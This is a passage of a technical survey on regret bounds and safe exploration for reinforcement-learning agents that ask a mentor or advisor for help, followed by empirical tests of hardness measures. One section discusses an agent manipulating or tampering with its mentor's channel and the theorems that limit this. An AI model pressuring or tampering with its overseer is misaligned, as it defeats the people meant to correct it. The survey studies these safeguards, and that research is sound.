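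### The whole run's risk has to vanish

To get a regret bound when mistakes may be fatal, a designer needs to control the risk over the entire run. Suppose an agent with a horizon of T steps has a 1/√T chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. This chance goes to zero as the horizon grows, which is the kind of guarantee sought in ordinary learning theory. But with 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2×10⁻⁴⁴.

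The total risk of a fatal mistake has to go to zero as T grows, not just stay small. If the agent has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake early in the run, however long the horizon, it loses up to 5% of all reward on average and its regret is linear. Since risk only adds up as a run continues, the designer must make the agent more careful from the first step when the horizon is longer.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem without any other reward. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities, because in real life an agent sees only whether a disaster happened. It learns only by asking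 the mentor what to do.

Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then without further assumptions there are cases where regret approaches 1, the worst possible value. In those cases, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

The proof divides the states, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the others. With a million sections, 100 million steps and 10,000 questions, the agent can ask about at most 1% of the sections and has to guess in the rest. A wrong guess carries a risk of at most one in two million, and half that on average. But the agent makes about 50 million wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about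 four in a million.

This construction works only if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex. Plaut and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes.

### When the agent asks

The agent also needs some way to tell that a state is unfamiliar. Plaut and his co-authors call their assumption local generalization. Treat each state as a point in an n-dimensional space, and let μ(s,a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in state s. If a(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then for some number L and any two states s and s′,

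| μ(s, a(s)) − μ(s, a(s′)) | ≤ L · (distance from s to s′).

An agent that borrows the mentor's action from a nearby state thus runs almost the same risk as the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar cancer risks. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the state should not treat the two as similar.

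As a simple example, suppose a machine's wear ranges from 0 to 1. The mentor services the machine when its wear exceeds 0.6 and runs it otherwise. Servicing is always safe, but running the machine at wear w > 0.6 blows it up with probability w − 0.6. Local generalization holds with L = 1.

The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a rule for asking:

1. The learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. One version keeps a weight for every policy in a large finite set, draws its prediction from the weighted votes, and cuts the weight of every policy that disagrees with an answer from the mentor.
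2. The agent searches its record of unfamiliar states for those where the mentor took the predicted action. If the nearest is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks, does what the mentor says and adds the state to the record.
3. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random on a small share of steps, to keep the learning algorithm supplied with answers.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the algorithm wrongly predicts "run" at a wear of 0.9. The mentor has never run the machine above 0.6, so every recorded example of running is at least 0.3 away, and the agent asks. The rule for asking lets the agent run the machine against the mentor's judgment only at a wear between 0.6 and 0.61, where the risk is at most 1%, and the learning algorithm keeps such mistakes rare.

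The agent only has to measure how far a new state is from the nearest recorded one. It does not need to know L or how the states are encoded.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* is the later and more ambitious paper, because it also covers reward. The environment is an MDP with no resets, in which some states may be unreachable from others and the number of states may be infinite. Regret is measured against the mentor's policy, which need not be optimal. The mentor's run is separate from the agent's and begins in the same starting state, so regret includes the full effect of the agent's early mistakes.

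Plaut and colleagues prove their bound by three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

In the easiest problem, the agent predicts the mentor's action at each step and then sees what it was. If an algorithm makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps of this kind, then an agent that sees the mentor's action on only a random k of T steps, and learns from those alone, makes at most (T/k)·R(k) mistakes on average. This is because the k steps are a random sample, so the mistake rate on them is, on average, the same as the rate on all T steps.

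The next reduction adds the possibility of catastrophe, along with the rule for asking in unfamiliar states. An unasked mistake now adds at most L·ε to the risk, so the total risk above the mentor's is at most

L · ε · (number of mistakes).

A smaller ε lowers the risk but makes more states unfamiliar, and the number of questions this causes grows like 1/εⁿ.

The last reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward without changing the algorithm. Since the agent never sees the values of μ, its guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, so the proof can use a μ that represents transition probabilities. With this μ, the guarantee means that the agent's chance of being in any given set of states, at any time, is close to the mentor's. If these chances differ by at most p, the agent loses at most p per step by being in worse states than the mentor, or p·T in total.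 It loses at most 1 more for each wrong action. The p·T term is the total risk multiplied by T, so regret is sublinear only if that risk goes to zero.

For 10,000 steps, one dimension, L = 1 and an algorithm that makes at most one mistake when it sees every answer, the theorem's settings are ε = 0.01 and k = 1,000. The agent makes at most 10 mistakes on average, and each adds at most 0.01 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.1. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.1·10,000 + 10, or 1,010.

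### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem requires the agent to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. This class must also satisfy one of two conditions.

The more demanding condition is a finite Littlestone dimension d, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the states can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. Many simple classes do not meet this condition. For example, if the mentor services the machine whenever wear exceeds an unknown threshold, the adversary can keep picking a wear level in the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie, and the learner may be wrong every time.

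The alternative is a finite VC dimension d together with smooth transitions. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the policy class allows every combination of two actions. It is 1 for the threshold policies, because no such policy services one machine and runs a more worn one. Transitions are σ-smooth if the probability that the next state falls in any set is at most 1/σ times the probability of that set under some fixed distribution. The environment therefore cannot keep confining the next state to ever narrower ranges.

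Under either condition, and if transitions satisfy local generalization,

regret ≤ C · L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·log T + 1/σ),

number of questions ≤ C · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Wⁿ]),

where C is some constant and W is the largest distance between two states that the agent visits. With a finite Littlestone dimension, the terms in 1/σ disappear. The theorem is for two actions, though a standard method extends it to more. The rewards themselves need no local generalization, because each wrong action loses at most 1 in immediate reward and the proof already limits the number of wrong actions. The agent never sees any rewards, so it can't set out to beat its mentor, as Mentee and Kosoy's agent can.

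Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee of sublinear regret, to their knowledge, for infinite-state MDPs with irreversible actions. It is directly relevant to Cohen's remark that a regret bound for a general agent would need an optimal teacher before every action. In their result, the teacher may be suboptimal, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero.

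### What local generalization demands

In the MDP theorem, local generalization applies to transition probabilities. If the agent in state s takes the mentor's action from state s′, the probability of reaching any set of next states may change by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

This is how the theorem handles Heaven or Hell. Pulling the wrong lever changes the probability of reaching hell from 0 to 1, so any state in which the mentor would pull the other lever must be at least 1/L away. Once ε is below 1/L, the agent can't mistake one state for the other, so it asks the mentor.

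But the machine with continuous wear violates this assumption. At a wear of 0.601, the mentor services the machine, which makes it new. If the agent instead took the mentor's action from 0.599, it would run the machine and wear it down further. The two actions lead to entirely different states, so the probabilities change by 1 over a distance of 0.002, and L would have to be at least 500. Closer pairs of states on either side of the switch need a larger L, so no finite value works. The condition allows the mentor to switch actions between neighbouring states only if both actions have nearly the same effects there.

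The remark about X-rays suggests measuring similarity so that states on opposite sides of the switch count as far apart, which makes the theorem apply again. However, whoever designs this measure must know roughly where the mentor switches actions, which is a large part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Their agent has to compute distances perfectly, and they compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. They add that the algorithm needs too much computation to run as it stands and assumes the agent can see the whole state.

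### The price of dimension

Average regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows how many steps this factor takes to reach 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Steps T | Time at one step per second | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | under 3 hours | 10³ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 12 days | 10⁵ |
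| 5 | 10¹² | 32,000 years | 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 10²² | 3×10¹⁴ years | 10²¹ |

In every row, ε is 0.01 and the mentor answers on a tenth of the steps. Reducing the factor to 0.01 takes 10⁸ steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ in ten dimensions. For the household robot with 40 features, reducing it even to 0.1 would take 10⁸² steps.

The number of dimensions matters so much because the space the agent has to become familiar with grows exponentially with it, as does the number of Ortner and Ryabko's cells. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded examples from the mentor could spare the agent many of these questions and improve the bound considerably.

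Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), for UCCRL, which has no mentor but assumes that every mistake can be repaired. So in these two upper bounds, irreversible actions don't worsen the rate when the agent can ask for help.

In an earlier paper by Plaut and colleagues, total risk in one dimension falls like T^(−1/3), faster than the T^(−1/4) in the later paper, but the agent needs on the order of T^(5/6) questions instead of T^(3/4).

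Agents in finite MDPs avoid the problem of dimension because, given enough time, they can ask about every state and need no measure of similarity. Maillard and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*. To deal with traps, they let the learner request sample runs from its current state. Their regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states and contains a quantity γ* that roughly reflects how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues say that γ* makes both the regret bound and the number of sample runs linear in T in the worst case, whereas their own bounds hold however bad an action is.

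## How good and how available the teacher must be

In *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, Cohen said that regret bounds are unrealistic for a general agent unless it asks an optimal teacher about every action. The table lists what five results for agents with outside help assume about the teacher.

| Result | What the teacher must be | How often the agent asks | Yardstick for the agent | What else must hold |
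|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Safe in every state, and optimal there with probability above ε | Order (1−γ)^(−1/4) times over a horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps | The optimal policy from the start | Finite MDP; a finite list of hypotheses about environment and advisor, with the truth among them |
| Plaut and colleagues | One fixed rule from a class the agent knows, good or bad | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times in T steps | The mentor, starting from the same state | Exact distances between states; local generalization |
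| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | Able to supply sample runs of any policy the learner specifies | Order log T sample steps | "Active regret", of order √T | Finite MDP from a large but limited class |
| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | Any fixed policy that the agent's prior includes | With a probability that goes to zero | The mentor, from the agent's current situation | A prior with finite entropy that includes the true environment |
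| Cohen and Hutter (pessimistic agent) | Any fixed policy that the agent's prior includes | With a probability that goes to zero | The mentor, from the agent's current situation | True environment in the model class; rewards that never fall to zero |

The claim is false if taken literally. Kosoy's advisor can be far from optimal, and Plaut's mentor can be arbitrarily bad. In both cases, the share of steps on which the agent consults the teacher goes to zero, and regret counts the full effect of early mistakes. The results in the last two rows aren't regret bounds, so they don't bear directly on the claim.

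Cohen's reason for the claim still holds, because the theorems don't make it certain that an agent acting on its own is acting optimally. They limit the expected loss, and an agent that meets its bound may still make a fatal mistake with some small probability. He also said "realistic", and whether the bounds are realistic depends on the second and last columns of the table.

### Whether a general agent can have such a teacher

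In a weaker form of the objection, the theorems hold but nobody could serve as the teacher. Kosoy's partial answer is that people already know how to avoid traps in any task they can accomplish, and an advisor can pass that knowledge on to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues likewise recommend their method for workplaces where an expert is already present, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons or a backup driver in an autonomous car.

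This answer applies to tasks that people can already do. Designers would also want a general agent to do tasks that nobody has done. On those tasks, the teacher may fail in several ways, which violate the assumptions of different theorems.

### When the teacher doesn't recognise the trap

Suppose somebody rewired the two-button machine overnight, so that red now services it and green wrecks it. The advisor doesn't know this and presses green as usual. Kosoy's theorem requires the advisor to take only safe actions, so the theorem no longer applies. Each of the agent's hypotheses also pairs a possible wiring with an advisor who presses the correct button, so none of them matches the true situation. When the advisor presses green, the agent takes this as proof that green is safe. If the damage took a while to show, the agent would go on to press green without asking.

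If the mentor would enter a trap, the assumptions of Plaut and colleagues can still hold, but their guarantee can become worthless. Suppose the mentor would enter an unfamiliar trap at step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run and earn nothing afterwards. The mentor's total reward is then at most 1,000. The bound in the one-dimensional example allowed a regret of 1,010 over 10,000 steps, so an agent that earned nothing in the whole run would satisfy it.

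By a corollary of their safety theorem, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent becomes almost certain, as β approaches 1, never to take an action that the mentor would never take. The corollary covers only what a computer can check within the limits they set. The mentor doesn't have to recognise that an action is dangerous, as long as the mentor would never take it anyway.

That is an advantage over relying on a person to watch the agent and step in, as in *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017). But it helps only with traps too elaborate for a person to fall into, not with those the mentor could set off while acting normally, such as the light switch in a room that has filled with odourless gas.

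In all the protocols with an advisor or mentor, the teacher answers a question with an action. It cannot say "I don't know", which is often the most useful thing an expert can say about a new situation. Sample runs, as in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, avoid this difficulty because they would expose a trap that nobody had noticed, but they require somewhere to try out a policy without doing harm. Kosoy's paper, which is about spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, assumes that no simulation captures enough of the physical world to train the agent reliably.

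### When the teacher is slow or absent

All the mentor and advisor theorems assume that the agent gets the answer before it has to act. Plaut and colleagues explicitly require this when catastrophes are possible, but in the standard model of online learning, where no mistake is fatal, their agent sees the mentor's answer after choosing its action.

If the teacher answers just after the agent acts, part of the proof still holds. In the example with 10,000 steps, the agent still makes at most ten wrong predictions on average. But each wrong prediction was nearly harmless only because the agent asked before acting whenever a state was unfamiliar. If the answer comes too late for that, a single wrong prediction may be fatal, and the regret bound no longer holds.

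An agent that can wait safely for answers is better off, although the theorems don't cover waiting. Suppose it acts once a second, answers take an hour, and it earns no reward while it waits. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, Kosoy's agent delegates at most about 1,280 times on average over a horizon of 100 million steps, so waiting would take up just under 5% of the horizon. In one dimension and ignoring constants, the agent of Plaut and colleagues may ask about a million questions in the same number of steps, so waiting would take 36 times as long as the run itself.

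Even if the mentor answers instantly, a million questions in a little over three years means one every 100 seconds, day and night. As the run gets longer, the share of steps on which this agent needs help goes to zero, but the total number of questions keeps growing. A designer who wants a longer run therefore has to keep the mentor on call throughout.

An absent mentor is most harmful to the pessimistic agent, because its safety proof relies on the agent deferring to the mentor whenever every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that this happens only finitely often, assuming the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive number. They don't say how many times it happens or when the last time is.

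Plaut and colleagues suggest using recorded examples, and Cohen and Hutter suggest an initial period with the mentor in charge. Either would reduce the need for a teacher on call by having the teacher do more of the work before the agent is on its own. This suits a human expert's schedule, but recordings familiarize the agent only with states that the mentor visited. If the agent later meets something quite different, it has to ask again.

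Plaut and colleagues also want to study cautious learning without a mentor, because one may not always be available. The agent would learn from experiences that are bad but not fatal, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their present model can't capture this because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. The idea seems promising where danger comes in degrees, as with a machine that shakes before it breaks, but the levers in Heaven or Hell give no such warning.

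### When the teacher can be manipulated or replaced

A mentor who changes their mind is a more serious problem for Plaut and colleagues' proof than one who is wrong, because the proof requires a single policy in the agent's known class to fit every answer. This assumption, called realizability, keeps the number of wrong predictions low. Without it, the usual bound on mistakes over k answered steps is the number the best policy in the class would make plus a term of order √k. Plaut and colleagues say this bound is too weak for their final result.

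In the same example, with 10,000 steps and 1,000 answers, the limit on wrong predictions rises from 10 to about 316, and the limit on total risk rises from 0.1 to about 3.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit on total risk then guarantees nothing.

Replacing the mentor openly is less harmful than persuading them. If the agent knows that a new person has taken over, it can start learning again, and the theorem applies from that moment. The agent's performance is then measured against the new mentor's, starting from whatever state the old arrangement left behind.

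In Kosoy's setting, the advisor's behavior depends only on the current state, so the state has to record whether anyone has tampered with the advisor. The 2019 theorem requires the advisor to be sane in every state, including those where someone has tampered with it. An earlier version of the result dropped this requirement for corrupt states, but required the advisor to be certain to avoid them.

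Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, so a mentor who does whatever a persuasive message says still satisfies their assumptions. The agent is then guaranteed, in the limit, to do at least as well as this mentor would after hearing the message, which is not a useful guarantee.

Their safety theorem gives some protection against manipulation itself. If the agent's interference with the mentor's channel has never happened, then with β high enough, the agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Another corollary shows that the agent then has no incentive to use such an event to gain reward, because its worst-case estimate of what follows is zero.

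This is a good result for crude tampering, provided that a computer can recognise the tampering from the agent's own history. Slight pressure on a person's judgment is harder to exclude, because the theorem protects only against unprecedented events. People influence one another in most conversations, so the mentor has probably experienced such pressure many times.

### When the agent can't tell that a situation is unfamiliar

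Even a good teacher can't help an agent that doesn't know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues' agent relies on exact distances to recognise an unfamiliar state.

If the true distance is never more than three times the measured one, the theorem still holds with 3L in place of L, so the agent's regret bound triples. A detector that sometimes misses an unfamiliar state is more dangerous. Suppose it misses 1% of unfamiliar states, at random, and every wrong prediction occurs in an unfamiliar state and is fatal if the detector misses that state. With ten wrong predictions in 10,000 steps, the expected number of fatal mistakes is 0.1, as large as the entire risk that the bound allowed. In a run of 100 million steps, the number of wrong predictions grows to about 100, and the expected number of fatal mistakes reaches 1. The total risk goes to zero only if the detector keeps improving as the run gets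 longer.

The Bayesian agents identify doubtful situations only by checking whether their hypotheses disagree. If the hypotheses do not include the true environment, they may all favor the same fatal action, and Kosoy's agent then has no reason to delegate.

Experiments suggest that knowing when to ask is hard even with an excellent teacher. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called YRC-Bench, in which an agent decides at each step whether to act or to hand control to an expert, and when to take control back. The agent, called the novice, has mastered its training tasks but then faces different ones, alongside an expert it has never encountered. The experts are programs that others can run at will, and the tasks cover simulated grid-based navigation, video games and robotic manipulation.

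For each step the expert takes, the benchmark deducts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per action. At α = 1, a novice that leaves every step to the expert ends up with a total reward of about zero. Danesh and colleagues test each method at several values of α and combine the results into one score, so that a method can't do well just by suiting one value.

A designer who wants to choose among methods before the expert is available needs to simulate the expert's help. Danesh and colleagues do this by training a weaker novice on only a few tasks and letting it ask the real novice for help on tasks the real novice has mastered. To make the simulation realistic, they have to know how well the real novice will do on the new tasks, and they left out several environments where they couldn't get the weaker novice close enough to that level.

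Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 rules for when to ask the expert, produced by 23 methods in 19 environments. The methods included asking at random with a fixed probability, detecting unfamiliar inputs and deep reinforcement learning. No method was consistently the best, and all did substantially worse than a near-optimal rule, which the researchers found by training directly on the new tasks with the expert present. They attribute this gap to the simple class of rules that the methods search, not to the rehearsal.

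These experts were competent at the new tasks, answered immediately and couldn't be persuaded to change their answers, so the gap comes from the decision about when to ask. But the novice couldn't practise asking beforehand, which makes its task harder than that of an agent that can ask from its first step. Each episode also starts afresh, so the scores don't measure how often a missed question would have been fatal in a single unbroken run.

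Danesh and colleagues didn't use people to find the best possible rule, because they think it is hard for a person to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help. If they are right, leaving the decision to a human supervisor wouldn't solve the problem either.

### The ceiling that a mentor sets

A guarantee measured against a mentor's performance ensures only that the agent does about as well as the mentor. Suppose a mentor always runs the familiar machine and never services it. The mentor earns about 0.4 per step in the long run, and Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to do the same. The agent has almost no regret relative to the mentor, but it earns about 0.51 less per step than the best policy for as long as it runs. More experience doesn't help, because the agent never sees a reward and has no reason to try servicing.

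For the two agents of Cohen and his co-authors, the mentor's level is a floor, but the theorems don't promise any improvement on it.

Kosoy's theorem does guarantee optimal behavior, but it requires more of the advisor. An advisor who never services a worn machine isn't sane in her sense, because they have no chance of taking the best action. An advisor who services it once in a hundred opportunities is sane for any ε below 0.01, which is enough for the agent's regret against the optimal policy to go to zero. The bounds grow moderately as good advice becomes rarer. With two actions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the regret bound by about 1.7 and the bound on the number of delegations by about 5.

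The other costs are higher. The advisor has to be safe without exception, and the agent has to keep a probability for each of its hypotheses, which Plaut and colleagues call intractable without strong assumptions. (They also write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states. In her theorem, it is the number of hypotheses that appears.)

A designer who doubts any single mentor might instead supply several policies and let the agent find the best one. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) gives the agent m complete policies in advance, perhaps from m advisors or from earlier tasks, and the agent asks no questions. Its algorithm, RLPA, estimates what each policy earns per step, adds a margin of error, and follows the policy with the highest sum until it has doubled its experience with that policy. If a policy's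 rewards fall too far below what its margin allows, RLPA drops it for the rest of the current trial. Each trial is twice as long as the one before and starts with all the policies again.

Regret against the best of the m policies is of order √(mT), apart from logarithms. The bound doesn't depend on the numbers of states and actions, because the agent never builds a model of its environment. With four policies and a 5% chance of failure, the bound falls below T after about 50 million steps, both for the machine with two states and for the household robot with a trillion. However, the theorem applies only once RLPA's guess for the bias span is at least as large as the best policy's bias span. The recommended guess is log T, which takes about 10¹³ steps to reach a span of 30.

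Azar and colleagues tested RLPA on square grids with four variants, each with its own pair of effective directions. RLPA was given the best policy for each variant but wasn't told which variant it was in. Averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 steps each, RLPA's regret per step hardly changed with grid size, while UCRL2's rose nearly to the maximum possible in that time. A third algorithm, given complete models of the four variants, did better than RLPA on small grids and worse on large ones. RLPA's regret rose briefly whenever a new trial began and it reconsidered policies it had already set aside.

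The optimal policy was among the four in every run, so the test didn't cover the case where all the advice is poor. In that case the agent loses a fixed amount per step compared with the optimal policy, as it would with one poor mentor. Over a long enough run it may do worse than UCRL2, which needs no advice. Azar and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can benefit from good advice and still learn the optimal policy when the advice is bad.

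Supplying several policies also removes the protection of a single trusted mentor. RLPA has to try the policies to estimate their rewards, and one of them may wreck the machine. Azar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the best policy has the same long-run average reward from every state, but that assumption fails if a wrecked machine can't be repaired. In Heaven or Hell, with one advisor for each lever, RLPA would have to follow one of them with no evidence about which is right.

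## Whether the bounds predict how real learners perform

One would expect the theory of finite MDPs to describe learning at least where the agent can recover from every mistake. Researchers have tested this in environments small enough for a computer to list every state. This lets them calculate the diameter and similar quantities exactly, and check whether algorithms do worse where the theory predicts that learning is harder.

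### Small environments of known hardness

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) introduced Colosseum, a software package for such tests. The paper distinguishes the difficulty of reaching every state from the difficulty of working out the best policy from the data. Colosseum calculates three measures of hardness. The diameter measures the first difficulty, and the environmental value norm measures the second. The norm is the largest standard deviation, over all states and actions, in the value of the next state if the agent acts optimally from then on. For the machine it is about 0.27, because running a sound machine has a one in ten chance of leading to a state worth 0.91 less. The third measure is the sum of 1/Δ over all suboptimal actions, where Δ is the value that the action loses.

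Conserva and Rauber changed one feature of a grid world at a time and compared the measures with the regret of an agent tuned for each grid. No measure tracked regret in every case. When the environment replaced more of the agent's actions with random ones, the diameter rose much faster than the regret. Reaching a chosen state takes very long in such a grid, but the agent's choices also matter less. When the grid grew, the regret rose faster than the diameter. The value norm rose only slowly with grid size and fell as actions became more random.

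They also ran algorithms with proven guarantees for 500,000 steps on 20 MDPs in each of four settings. In single runs without resets, UCRL2 did best on average. Its normalised regret per step was 0.17 in ergodic MDPs and 0.28 in communicating ones, compared with 0.59 and 0.69 for PSRL and 0.85 and 0.38 for an optimistic form of Q-learning. In the ergodic MDPs, UCRL2's regret was higher where the diameter and the value norm were larger, as expected from the theory. PSRL's poor result is weak evidence about its regret bound, because the algorithm often hit a ten-minute limit on computing time before taking a quarter of its steps.

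The theory therefore gets the direction roughly right for an algorithm it was built for, but its bound is too large to guarantee anything except on very small MDPs. With 500,000 steps and a 5% chance of failure, the UCRL2 bound falls below T, the number of steps, only for MDPs with at most three states, so it guarantees nothing even for a two-by-two grid, which has four. UCRL2 still did well on many grids, but it failed on some other MDPs. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a pyramid of states, going left or right at each step, and finds the large reward only in the bottom right corner. On the three communicating versions, UCRL2's normalised regret per step was between 0.90 and 0.99.

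### What predicted the success of deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of states with a neural network. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked whether existing bounds predict when this approach works. They listed every state and transition of 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from computer-generated games, and 33 grid worlds. They ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. Both explore largely by acting at random. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

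The study measured sample complexity, the number of steps an algorithm needs for a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy, instead of regret. The table compares five bounds with the number of steps PPO needed in the environments it solved. Here, T is the length of an episode. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the bound puts the environments in exactly the right order of difficulty.

| Bound | What it depends on | Rank correlation with PPO | Typical factor of error |
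|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Actions and episode length | 0.24 | 72 billion |
| Systematic exploration | S·A·T | 0.26 | 20 |
| Covering length | Episodes of random play needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million |
| Planning window | How many steps of reward the agent must consider | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | See below | 0.81 | 31 |

The bound for systematic exploration, which comes from optimistic algorithms, is typically off by a factor of only 20, but it ranks the environments by difficulty hardly better than the worst-case bound does.

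The effective horizon came from the surprising observation that in 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action that would lead to the most reward if it acted at random from then on. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and his co-authors turned this into an algorithm called GORP. At the first step of an episode, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions until the episode ends, and repeats this m times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average total, then does the same for the second step, and so on. With A actions, this takes T²·A^k·m steps in all. The effective horizon H is the smallest value of

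k + log_A(m)

with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, so GORP needs T²·A^H steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, there are three actions and H is at most 10.2. That gives at most about 180 million steps. The worst-case bound gives about 10²⁵, and both PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

A correlation of 0.81 is impressive, but the effective horizon is defined in terms of one particular algorithm's performance, and DQN's step counts alone predict PPO's with a correlation of 0.77. Calculating it also requires a complete table of the environment, which a learner doesn't have, so it can only explain success afterwards. It was less accurate at predicting what happened when the researchers added rewards that guide the agent towards its goal. Its correlation with the resulting change in step count was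 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.70 for the planning window on DQN. The bounds that ignore rewards could not predict any change.

### Two locks with the same number of states

A simple example shows how a worst-case bound can differ so much from actual performance. Suppose an agent sets 20 switches one after another, each up or down, and only one combination opens a lock. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the lock and nothing otherwise, it can only try combinations until one works. It has to try half of the million or so combinations for an even chance of success, which takes about 10 million steps.

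Now suppose the lock gives a reward of 1 for each correct switch until the first mistake. The agent can try both positions of the first switch, keep the one that is rewarded, and go on to the next. This takes 40 episodes, or 800 steps. It takes no longer if the lock gives all the reward at the end of the episode, because the agent can still tell from the total which position was right.

Both locks have the same numbers of states, actions and steps. A bound that depends only on these numbers has to hold for the harder lock, so it allows 10 million steps for both. A better proof can't change this, because Boone and Zhang already reach the best possible worst-case rate for average reward, and the MDPs that set this rate resemble the harder lock. Most environments that people build for agents, and probably most tasks they would want done, give some sign of progress.

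Some theorists therefore prove bounds that depend on the particular MDP. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies both worst-case and MDP-dependent bounds, and compares them to supervised learning bounds that hold for any data distribution and those that adapt to the distribution at hand. MDP-dependent bounds can, for example, depend on how random the MDP is. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) points out that an earlier bound meant to account for variance still grew like √T in deterministic MDPs, where a learner needs to see each transition only once.

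### What later tests added and corrected

In a deterministic environment, an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed this shortcut by modifying the same 155 environments to repeat the previous action with 25% probability at each step. GORP then solved only 26 of them. A new version, SQIRL, uses a neural network to estimate the value of random play, so it can learn from similar states when it never sees the same one twice. SQIRL solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and in none where both failed. This suggests that the effective horizon partly explains why random exploration works, and that generalization accounts for the rest of the learners' success.

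*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the pattern. It suggests that deep reinforcement learning approximates a policy obtained by starting from random behaviour and conditioning it on success. In 140 small random MDPs, a measure of such a policy's incoherence rose with the estimated effective horizon.

The main correction came from Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*. They trained DQN on many variants of four types of environment. Two types were grids with fewer than 100 states, and the other two were versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. The agent received either a list of numbers describing the state or an image of it. The underlying MDP was the same in both cases, so its diameter, gaps and effective horizon were also the same.

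A linear model that used all three measures, together with the type of environment and the type of input, accounted for only 9% of the variation in DQN's regret. Separate models for each type of input accounted for 60% of the variation with lists of numbers and 30% with images. Images raised DQN's regret in the simple grids but lowered it in Freeway and Breakout. Among the variants of Freeway, only the type of input had a statistically significant effect. Conserva and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from how the agent represents its input, which no measure based on a table of states can capture.

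This shows that the effective horizon is not a general measure of difficulty. It doesn't refute the earlier correlation of 0.81, which concerned the number of steps needed to find an optimal policy in environments that PPO could solve. The new study covers only four types of environment and mainly one algorithm, although PPO gave similar results.

How algorithms compare also depends on the length of the test. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) compared deep learning algorithms on Atari games with about 100,000 steps of experience and with 200 million frames. Performance in one regime did not reliably predict performance in the other, and the paper argues that many recent studies drew wrong conclusions by assuming that it did. For the same reason, we can't infer which algorithm is best in the long run from 500,000 steps in Colosseum,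 or choose one for 500,000 steps from a long-run bound.

### Are the bounds a poor guide to capable agents?

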